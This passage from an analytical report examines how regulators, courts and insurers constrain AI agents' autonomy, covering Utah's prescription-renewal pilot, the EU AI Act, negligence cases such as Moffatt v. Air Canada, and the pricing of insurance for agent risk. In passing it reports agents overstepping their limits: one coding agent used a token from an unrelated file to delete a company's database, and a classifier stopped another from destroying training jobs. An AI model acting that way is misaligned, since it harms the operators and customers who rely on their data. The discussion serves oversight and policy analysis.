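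Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the work always stops for a person, from an escalation, which happens only if the system decides that it needs one. Utah's first phase is a checkpoint, and the next relies on escalation. The 65 requests are the ones that the system did not escalate, so without a doctor's review they would go straight to the pharmacy unless the system improved.

The 9 percent figure is not an error rate, because a doctor can ask for a lab result that turns out to be normal, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting may also come to harm. But the figure could also be too low, since the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered and might not notice if it had failed to ask about something. One objection reported in Drug Topics (2026) is that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril,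 a blood pressure drug, but the system cannot. In May the AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared the benefits with the limited information on which doctors routinely renew prescriptions.

The threshold of 250 is also modest. Like an employer's short error-free trial, 250 clean renewals can't confidently rule out a dangerous error rate just below 1.2 percent. The FDA set target percentages for IDx-DR before the trial and used graders who could not see the program's answer. In Utah, the reviewers know what the system has recommended, and the published condition for autonomy is a number of reviews. Before the launch, Doctronic's system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, but the company reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care is a different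 task from renewing prescriptions.

The doctors on Utah's medical licensing board had no say in the agreement, though one would expect them to act as gatekeepers. The state's licensing division could represent the medical profession in the negotiations without consulting them. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot because a renewal can require a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The state replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and the pilot continued.

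Judging by the published evidence, I think Utah has so far been bolder than the FDA but more cautious than its reputation suggests. The test will be how Utah acts when a class of medication reaches 250 reviews. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford, who worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after an institution has accepted it, and those changes receive less scrutiny than the first version did. Utah has already signed a second agreement on prescription renewals, with Legion Health. Doctronic is also talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

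### When the law requires a person to decide

Some rules limit autonomy by requiring a human to make the decision, however accurate the system is. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, though it requires less than people often assume. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and firing, software for judging people's creditworthiness, and many medical devices.

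Article 14 mainly governs how high-risk systems are designed. Their makers must build them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes close only for remote identification by biometric features such as faces, where normally two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a company could argue for anything from an approval prompt before each step to a supervisor with a stop button. That supervisor would be an observer on the scale of Feng and colleagues.

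Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, count five duties in it:

1. follow the maker's instructions;
2. assign competent people to oversee the system;
3. ensure that the input data are good enough;
4. monitor the system and keep logs;
5. suspend its use if risks emerge.

They read most of these as duties of care, which an organisation can meet even if harm occurs. But they consider the duty to suspend absolute once the user has reason to think there may be a risk.

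The evidence of compliance with these rules is largely documents. A regulator can check that someone received training and that logs exist, but Reed and colleagues fear that compliance will become box-ticking. Whether following the procedures makes anyone safer depends on how well lawmakers guessed which ones would prevent harm.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk duties are therefore not yet evidence that European institutions restrain agents.

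California chose a narrower rule in September 2026, when it banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. The ban holds even if an employer can show that its agent judges staff better than its managers do. A violation is clear when an agent dismisses someone with no human involved. But a ban of this kind does not by itself prevent an agent from monitoring employees, compiling the case against one of them and recommending dismissal, as long as a person makes the decision.

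That person may then approve by habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 recommended dismissals are unjustified. Managers no more attentive than the testers would stop one or two of the 10. I expect managers to do better, since they usually know the employee and have to face the consequences, but a head office that processes hundreds of cases from a list may not. Reed and colleagues say the regulated organisation is responsible for countering rubber-stamping through training and procedures. An employer could have managers write down the reasons for a dismissal before seeing the agent's recommendation, and could include cases with a known answer to check whether anyone is reading them.

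### Duties to achieve an outcome

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers and the market, relies heavily on outcomes. Its *Principles for Businesses* state what firms must achieve and largely leave the means to them. A firm that wants an agent to move customers' savings between accounts would not need a permit for the agent. But if the agent put customers into unsuitable products, the firm would have failed in its duty, and the responsible senior managers might have to answer for it personally.

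Under this approach, a firm may give a system as much autonomy as it is willing to answer for. In theory this solves the problem of habitual approval, because the firm is responsible for a bad result even if a person signed off on it. Data protection works in a similar way, and authorities there have refused to treat a system's autonomy as an excuse. Reed and colleagues cite the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system marked people from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

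Reed and colleagues, whose research group at Queen Mary University of London receives funding from Microsoft, doubt that such duties are as strict in practice as their wording suggests. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed it will only have to put things right for the future. Regulators chiefly ask for governance, meaning procedures to identify risks, install safeguards, watch for failures and correct them. Governance can reduce a risk but not eliminate it, so a severe penalty is hard to justify for an isolated failure at a firm that followed these procedures. The duty to achieve a result thus becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute.

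Suppose an AI agent saves a bank £1 million a year but has a 2 percent chance each year of a failure that would bring a £100 million penalty. The expected penalty is £2 million a year, so the bank keeps a person in charge. If good paperwork reduces the penalty to £25 million, the expected penalty falls to £500,000 and the bank lets the agent run on its own, even though the agent is no more reliable and customers bear the same risk.

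The argument is persuasive as a reading of how regulators behave, but it is inferred from their policies, not from a count of their decisions. One policy Reed and colleagues quote, from the UK's Information Commissioner, also allows the office to use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases. For agents, the softening has barely begun. British regulators' work on guidance for autonomous AI is still limited to research papers and consultations, and in the FCA's Mills Review of 2026, whether a firm could plead its system's autonomy as a defence is left for future reform of liability law. For now, firms have a formally strict duty whose practical requirements are vague. Reed and colleagues think this makes firms reluctant to build safeguards at all, since the regulator might later find those safeguards inadequate.

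Outcome duties can also discourage monitoring, because a firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence of its own failures, while a firm that hardly looks can plead ignorance. Bias that a bank finds through monitoring for the FCA could also put it in breach of data protection law. A regulator can counter this by treating the absence of monitoring as a failure in itself, but then it is again prescribing how firms must achieve an outcome.

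It is also unclear how good a result the regulator should expect. Reed and colleagues suggest an agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard for permission before use, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A human standard is easy to understand, but it can be too low. IDx-DR would have beaten the ophthalmologists in those three earlier studies even with a sensitivity of 75 percent, the level its trial had to rule out.

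Judging each decision by a human standard also misses errors that many firms make at once. Human advisers make different mistakes, but firms whose agents run on the same model may all sell the same asset on the same morning, even though each firm might have met its own duty until then. According to Reed and colleagues, the Mills Review therefore recommends that the FCA develop its own AI agents to watch for patterns across firms.

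### Agents that need no permit

The FDA could demand a trial of IDx-DR because a company wanted to sell it for one medical purpose. A general-purpose agent has no single intended purpose. Its developer doesn't know whether a customer will use it to sort invoices or to edit patients' records, and the customer who connects it to the records may not realise that there is a regulator to ask. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have to document them, but Reed and colleagues point out that this documentation cannot cover the risks of each particular use. The AI Act addresses some of these cases. A clinic that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one can take on the legal duties of its maker, once those duties start to apply. Few clinics could meet them, so the rule ought to discourage clinics that know about it from trying.

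*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes regulating the agent itself instead of its purpose. Regulation would rely on measuring how rigid the model's preferences are, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal. Developers would have to test for these properties before release, and regulators would set lower limits for sensitive fields. The measurements would come from probes, simple statistical tools that estimate a property from the model's internal activity, and the same method would let an operator turn each property up or down.

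If the probes worked, a regulator could write a number into a permit. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the approach. It would also miss much of what went wrong in the accidents, because no measurement of the model would have shown what the token at PocketOS could delete. A ceiling for hospitals works only if somebody knows that the agent is being used in a hospital.

Regulators have more success with general-purpose agents when the law governs an act rather than a product, because such a law also covers software that its maker sells for no particular purpose. California's rule on firing applies whether the employer bought specialised personnel software or gave a coding agent access to the staff database. Laws on who may prescribe medication work the same way, which is why Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah even though the FDA did not intervene.

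Enforcement depends on someone noticing the act. A driverless car is easy to spot, and anyone can photograph one blocking a fire engine. But when an agent renews a prescription through a doctor's login, the record shows that the doctor renewed it.

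## How courts assign responsibility after harm

Courts deal with AI agents mostly after something has gone wrong. A judge decides who must bear a particular loss, rather than licensing or testing the agent beforehand, and other organisations in the same position read the decision and adjust. If a hospital had to compensate a patient because its agent renewed the wrong drug, lawyers at other hospitals would ask whether a doctor had checked the renewal. Some hospitals would then introduce a check, although no law required one.

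In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand set out a test under which someone is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's renewals does $50,000 worth of harm, an expected $5 per renewal, and that a doctor's check costs $2. If doctors catch half of the harmful renewals, the check prevents $2.50 of harm, and a hospital that skips it is negligent under this test. If they catch only 13.6 percent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the check prevents 68 cents of harm and the hospital may drop it. Inattentive review thus weakens the legal case for having any review, although a judge could reply that the hospital should have organised the review better. Courts rarely do this arithmetic openly, and usually ask what a reasonable organisation would have done.

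### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose one of the car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS accident had sued.

| Element | What the rental firm must show | Where the agent makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant had to take care not to harm firms like this one | PocketOS had the firm as a customer, but the makers of the agent and the hosting company never dealt with it |
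| Breach | The defendant took less care than a reasonable company would | Few settled standards exist for supervising agents, and PocketOS had written safety rules |
| Causation | The carelessness led to the loss, and a loss of that kind was foreseeable | The agent itself chose to look for a token in an unrelated file |
| Damage | The firm suffered a loss that the law compensates | The data came back, and negligence law is often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses |

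A contract with PocketOS might give the firm an easier claim, but only against PocketOS.

Because the agent chose to look for the token, every defendant can blame someone else. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this as the "many hands" problem, in which one company designs the model, another builds the agent, a third deploys it and a fourth uses it. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also warns against applying to AI agents the legal rule that a person's liability for a human representative's wrongs depends on how much control the person has. That rule would reward companies for supervising their agents less.

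Kolt would instead consider which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to repair it. In the rental firm's case, these criteria point partly to Railway, which could have delayed deletions requested by programs, and partly to PocketOS, which had left a powerful token in a file.

Foreseeability is harder to settle. Courts generally hold people liable only for harms they could have foreseen, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software this unpredictable. Much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would find this token on that day, but by April 2026 anyone who followed the news knew that coding agents sometimes delete databases. Each famous accident makes the next one easier to foresee, so news reports may affect liability even if they are poor evidence of how common accidents are.

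Agents also make it easier to prove what they did, because they can record every action automatically, as Kolt notes. Such a log is often better evidence than a human witness's memory. An agent's account of its own reasons, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is much weaker evidence.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its AI tells a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives, and it replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. The airline then refused the reduction because its policy excluded applications after travel.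 The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with this policy.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which is negligence in making false statements. It found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full price. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot simply part of the website. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

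Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on contract terms without producing them, and gave no information about how the chatbot worked and no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. A company with a stronger defence might get a better result. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially, and no court has to follow it.

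The case is also simpler than most accidents with agents would be, because the chatbot only gave advice and Moffatt bought the tickets. If an airline's AI agent cancelled a passenger's booking by mistake, the passenger would not have relied on any statement and would need a different claim, probably for breach of contract. But the refusal to treat the software as a separate wrongdoer would easily apply there too, so a company that lets software deal with customers on its behalf has little prospect of blaming the software.

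### Workday and the employers' decisions

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued the company in 2023, claiming that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not his prospective employer, so he first had to show that anti-discrimination law applied to it.

American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In this legal sense, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and the alleged agent here is Workday, not its software. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the federal court in northern California rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday was an agent,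 since its customers had allegedly delegated their traditional function of rejecting and advancing applicants to it.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. The claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as quoted in JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*. She also held that common evidence could answer the main question regardless of how much weight each employer gave to the software's recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants may therefore be able to join the case even if the employer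 promises that a recruiter has the final say.

All of these rulings are preliminary, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the bar for inviting others to join is low and that the court looks much harder after the two sides have exchanged evidence, when defendants usually ask it to break up the group. In 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Workday disagreed and pointed to two federal appeals courts that had held the opposite, HR Dive reports. On 22 June Lin also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal the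 age ruling immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

If Workday loses, vendors could no longer assume that only their customers will be held liable for decisions made by the vendors' software. Vendors would then have their own reason to limit what the software may decide. This matters because one vendor's error can affect applicants at thousands of employers, and each employer would see only its own rejections, while a suit against the vendor brings them together.

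The case also shows that courts can remain gatekeepers when a regulator withdraws. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Mobley's suit continued because a private claimant does not need an agency's help.

### Amazon and a shopper's permission

Amazon v. Perplexity concerns access rather than damage. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that AI agents were not welcome in its store, tried to block the assistant and sent a cease-and-desist letter. Comet did not identify itself in a way that let Amazon recognise when the assistant was active. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent.

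In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. Search Engine Journal reports that she treated the shopper's consent and Amazon's authorisation as separate requirements, so a shopper who gave Comet a password did not also give it the right to use that password on the site. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit soon paused her order and set it aside on 4 August.

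The appeal turned on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps as the court understood them:

1. The browser on the user's own computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction about what to do on the page.
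4. The assistant carries it out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that the user gains access, with the assistant's help. The assistant does not count as gaining access itself, because the statute covers access by a person, however advanced the tool. The court was also wary of Amazon's interpretation because the same statute defines a crime, and that interpretation might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

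The ruling addresses only the meaning of "access" in these two laws, as applied to this assistant on this site, and whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify an order before trial. The court left other claims open, such as torts. The ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents, and by September Amazon had also blocked Meta's AI, Muse, from its store (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

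The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to reconsider its ruling, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeals court. On 1 December the trial court dismissed part of the amended case but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has decided whether Perplexity is liable.

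The Harvard JOLT Digest, a student-run law publication, objects that the ruling makes liability depend on where the software runs, just as agents are moving from users' machines to their providers' servers. The same shopping task, done with the user's permission and over Amazon's objection, could be lawful or unlawful depending on where the agent runs. WSGR Data Advisor, which a law firm publishes, already advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. A company can follow that advice without making its agent more reliable or asking the user to approve anything, so the ruling gives it a reason to change the agent's design but not to limit what the agent does on its own.

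A doctor who lends an agent a hospital login resembles the shopper who used Comet. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the doctor, not the agent's maker, would be accessing the records, so the hospital might have no claim against the maker under the anti-hacking law. It would still have power over the doctor as an employer. The court did not consider such a case, and hospital records are more sensitive than a shop's. But if the same reasoning applies, institutions will probably have to control borrowed logins mainly through their own staff.

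### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts directly control their own proceedings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and his side filed a brief citing six decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received a false confirmation. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

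Most such filings involve chatbots rather than agents, but the lawyers made a mistake similar to delegating too much to an agent, and it put the client and the court at risk. The gatekeeper's position is different, however, because the judge reads the filing, has authority over the lawyer who signed it, and can impose a penalty without waiting for proof of damage.

The penalties vary widely. Some judges only issue a warning. In 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations from earlier cases were false. The same year, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring anyone, so she removed three lawyers from a case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the professional authorities. England's High Court has warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. Courts generally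 allow lawyers to use AI but hold them responsible for the result, and some judges also require them to disclose its use.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, records such decisions from around the world in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and has continued to grow. The count shows that *Mata* was not an isolated case and that the publicity it received did not end the practice.

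The database cannot be used to calculate how often lawyers rely on invented material. It covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had done so, which leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It also doesn't count filings that were prepared with AI and contain no false citations. A rise in the number of cases may reflect better detection. If courts caught one false citation in ten in one year and one in three the next, the count would more than triple without any change in behaviour. Many entries also concern people who represent themselves and have no law licence to lose.

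The number of false filings might have been much higher without sanctions, so the count doesn't show that sanctions fail either. But sanctions should work unusually well here, because false filings are easy to detect, the responsible lawyer's name is on the document, and that lawyer's career is at stake. Hundreds of cases have occurred even under these conditions, which is a reason to doubt that occasional lawsuits alone will stop people from giving agents more autonomy than their reliability justifies.

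### Why the usual remedies may fit agents badly

When one person acts for another, the law tries to control the representative through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three may work poorly when the representative is software.

Bonuses and penalties work only on someone who wants money. An AI agent does not want it by default, and a developer who trained it to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that the law is meant to prevent. Such incentives are also designed to correct disloyalty, as when a manager can do the job but prefers not to. An AI agent that gives a customer false information often lacks the competence to do better.

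Monitoring can only find problems, and even that is hard because agents work fast, in great numbers and sometimes on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who argue that relying on people to oversee systems designed to improve on human performance is circular. A second AI system could monitor the first, but it can fail too, and people may trust the pair more than they should.

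Enforcement normally relies on dismissal, legal penalties or disgrace. Prison and a bad reputation do not deter an AI agent, and switching one off may be costly once a business depends on it.

Much of this concerns punishing the software, which the courts in these cases do not plan to do. Air Canada paid Moffatt, Mobley is suing a company, and judges fine lawyers. Companies do care about money, and they can respond to a judgment by buying a better agent or giving the current one less access. Kolt recognises this. He proposes liability for the people and companies responsible as one remedy, and says he is not arguing that agency law applies directly to AI agents.

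His point about monitoring still holds despite the reply. A company can respond to the threat of liability only if it can tell which of its agent's actions are risky. Otherwise, it must either withdraw the agent or accept the risk, and a company facing competition may accept it.

Kolt also describes how liability could backfire. If courts expected more care from an agent built for one field, as they expect more of a specialist doctor, large developers might sell only general-purpose agents to avoid the higher standard. Smaller companies with less money for testing would then build the medical and legal agents.

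### Losses that never reach a judgment

Moffatt got a decision 15 months after buying the first ticket, even though the tribunal was designed for speed. By July 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued, the court had still not ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates. Until it does, an employer choosing screening software has to guess the answer, and the product may have changed by the time the court rules.

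Many lawsuits end in a settlement rather than a ruling. The claimant may get money sooner, but a settlement sets no precedent, and if its terms are confidential, other companies learn little about what went wrong. A company that expects to lose has good reason to settle before a judge sets a rule that would apply to all its other customers.

Other harms produce no claim at all. Applicants whom software rejects may never learn why, and few people would sue over C$650. Suppose that a chatbot misled 1,000 customers, each lost what Moffatt lost, and ten of them claimed. The airline would pay about C$6,500 for C$650,000 of harm. A C$50,000 repair to the chatbot would be well worth making on Learned Hand's test, but the airline would save money by leaving it broken. Collective suits like Mobley's narrow this gap if the claimants' losses are similar enough. (Air Canada told Moffatt a year before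 the decision that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, so a complaint sometimes does the work of a lawsuit.)

A near miss gives nobody grounds to sue. When auto mode's classifier stopped Claude from destroying training jobs at Anthropic, there was no damage and so no claim, although the episode was as informative about the permissions involved as an accident would have been.

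Liability deters less when the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets can't pay a $100 million judgment, so it has little financial reason to take more care to avoid that judgment than a $2 million one, unless its customers or investors require it to carry insurance.

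## How insurers price, restrict or refuse agent risk

Insurers charge a start-up regular premiums in advance for promising to pay a court judgment it could never afford. They may also refuse to cover it, and while most businesses can carry on after a refusal, some can't. Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance, and doctors and lawyers find it hard to practise without a professional policy. An insurer that won't cover a hospital's prescription agent therefore has more power than one that turns down a start-up's coding agent.

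### From application to policy

Underwriting is the process by which an insurer decides whether to take on a risk and on what terms. For an AI agent it has roughly six steps:

1. The insurer gets a description of the risk. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, lists what it should ask about an agent: what authority the company has delegated, what controls apply, which actions need approval first, and which systems the agent can change.
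2. It estimates how often a loss will occur and how large it will be. The product of the two is the expected loss.
3. It sets conditions, such as a requirement that a person approve large payments.
4. It sets a price, the premium, which has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and profit, and a margin in case the estimate is wrong.
5. It sets a limit, the most it will pay, and usually a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears.
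6. It excludes the kinds of loss it does not want to cover. If too little remains to be worth insuring, it declines.

Zhu, an engineer at New York University, argues that autonomy should be a "first-order rating variable" because it affects how often claims arise and how large they are. The same model poses a modest risk when it drafts letters under supervision but a much greater one inside a payment system.

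This is a proposal, but at least one insurer plans to work in a similar way. Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized American businesses, will add three AI factors to the information it usually uses to score applicants, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). The factors are observability (how the business monitors its AI tools), autonomy (what authority the tools have) and governance (what controls apply to their use).

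### How a premium could pay for a reviewer

The price could matter in a case like one of Cowbell's scenarios, in which an agent at a bookkeeping firm uses outdated tax rates and files clients' returns without human review. The clients have to pay penalties, so they sue the firm.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an accountant at such a firm now approves every return, and the firm could save $40,000 a year by letting the agent file alone. The accountant would then go from approver to observer on Feng and colleagues' scale. The firm has $100,000 in assets, and a serious error would cost clients $500,000. The insurer charges 1.5 times the expected loss.

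| | Accountant approves each return | Agent files alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error in a year | 1% | 10% |
| Expected loss | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Premium for full cover | $7,500 | $75,000 |

If the firm drops the review, it saves $40,000 but its premium rises by $67,500, so it keeps the accountant even though no law or court requires it to.

Without insurance, the firm would drop the review. It can lose only its own $100,000, so the extra 9 percentage points of risk would cost it an average of $9,000 a year, and it would be $31,000 better off overall. Its clients would bear most of the added risk.

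The premium has this effect only if the insurer knows whether anyone reviews the returns. If it can't tell, it has to charge firms the same premium whether or not they review. Dropping the review then saves a firm the full $40,000, and the insurer pays for the extra errors. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insurance to weaken the policyholder's reasons to take care.

A low limit also weakens the effect. If the policy pays at most $100,000, dropping the review raises the premium by only $13,500. Even after counting the $9,000 of extra risk to its own assets, the firm gains $17,500 by letting the agent file alone. Such limits are realistic. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber insurance that might get only $500,000 for an AI claim.

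### Why agents are hard to price

Car insurers can look up how often drivers of a given age crash. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND says that insurers have few past claims to consult for agents, and that even the developers are still learning what the systems do. Zhu expects insurers to do what they did in the early years of cyber insurance, when they priced policies from imagined scenarios and estimates of exposure until they had enough real claims.

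The questions cyber insurers already ask are of limited help. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that no standard precaution against hacking would have made a difference in 329 of them. A password check confirms who is logged in, but not whether an authorised agent is making a sensible payment. Kenneally coded the incidents herself and has a product to sell, and publicly reported incidents aren't a random sample. Her main finding is still plausible, because better passwords would not have stopped any of the famous deletions by users' own agents.

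It is also unclear whether a cyber policy covers such a deletion. These policies generally require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent that destroys records with valid credentials may not count as one. Infosecurity Magazine uses the PocketOS accident to show that insurance may cover less of a company's loss as the company gives its agents more autonomy. A company attacked by somebody else's agent, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, is in a better position. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies respond to unauthorised access whoever or whatever commits it. The operator of the attacking agent has less certain cover.

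A larger problem is that many policyholders use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 companies will claim each year, and the total will rarely exceed $13 million. Now suppose all 10,000 use one model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a faulty update causes the loss at every company. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If it collects $15 million a year, it would need nearly 67 years of premiums to cover the $1 billion.

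*The coverage gap*, published by aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. They would find it harder to absorb thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. This exclusion lets an insurer price each customer's risk separately, but it leaves the customer without cover for the fault it can do least about.

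National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that an AI system may also repeat an error across one company's whole customer base before anyone notices. Stewarts adds that the payout then depends on how the policy groups losses. Suppose a payment agent makes 1,000 wrong payments of $2,000 each, and the deductible is $5,000 per event. If each payment counts as a separate event, the insurer owes nothing, because every loss is below the deductible. If they all count as one event, it owes $1,995,000, or the policy's limit if that is lower.

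### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

Most insurance policies don't mention AI, so they neither explicitly cover AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. Aon estimates that over 90 percent of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. Insurers didn't price silent cover with agents in mind, so it doesn't restrain their autonomy. It also leaves the insurer and policyholder to argue about the wording after a loss.

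An insurer can end the silence with an exclusion. In the United States the standard wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO wrote three optional forms for general liability insurance, effective from January 2026. General liability covers claims by outsiders for injury, damage to property, and wrongs such as defamation, which insurers group under "personal and advertising injury". Carrier Management gives Verisk's descriptions of the forms:

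| Form | What it removes if the claim arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed-operations cover, which applies after a product is sold or a job is finished |

ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. That probably describes the model inside most current agents, but Verisk is still considering separate exclusions for agents. Some insurers have also written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley, for example, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans.

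The figure usually cited for the spread of exclusions is 2,369, which Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes as the number of generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, which reviewed state filings up to 31 July. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that the review found 4,078 records across the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, of which 2,369 were already in force. The records also cover several kinds of policy besides general liability.

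The thousands of records may reflect the decisions of a fairly small number of companies. Each record belongs to one state, so an insurer that files a single form in all 50 jurisdictions adds about 50 records. A separate analysis by Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found that seven insurers accounted for over 60 percent of the generative-AI exclusions filed in the first months of 2026.

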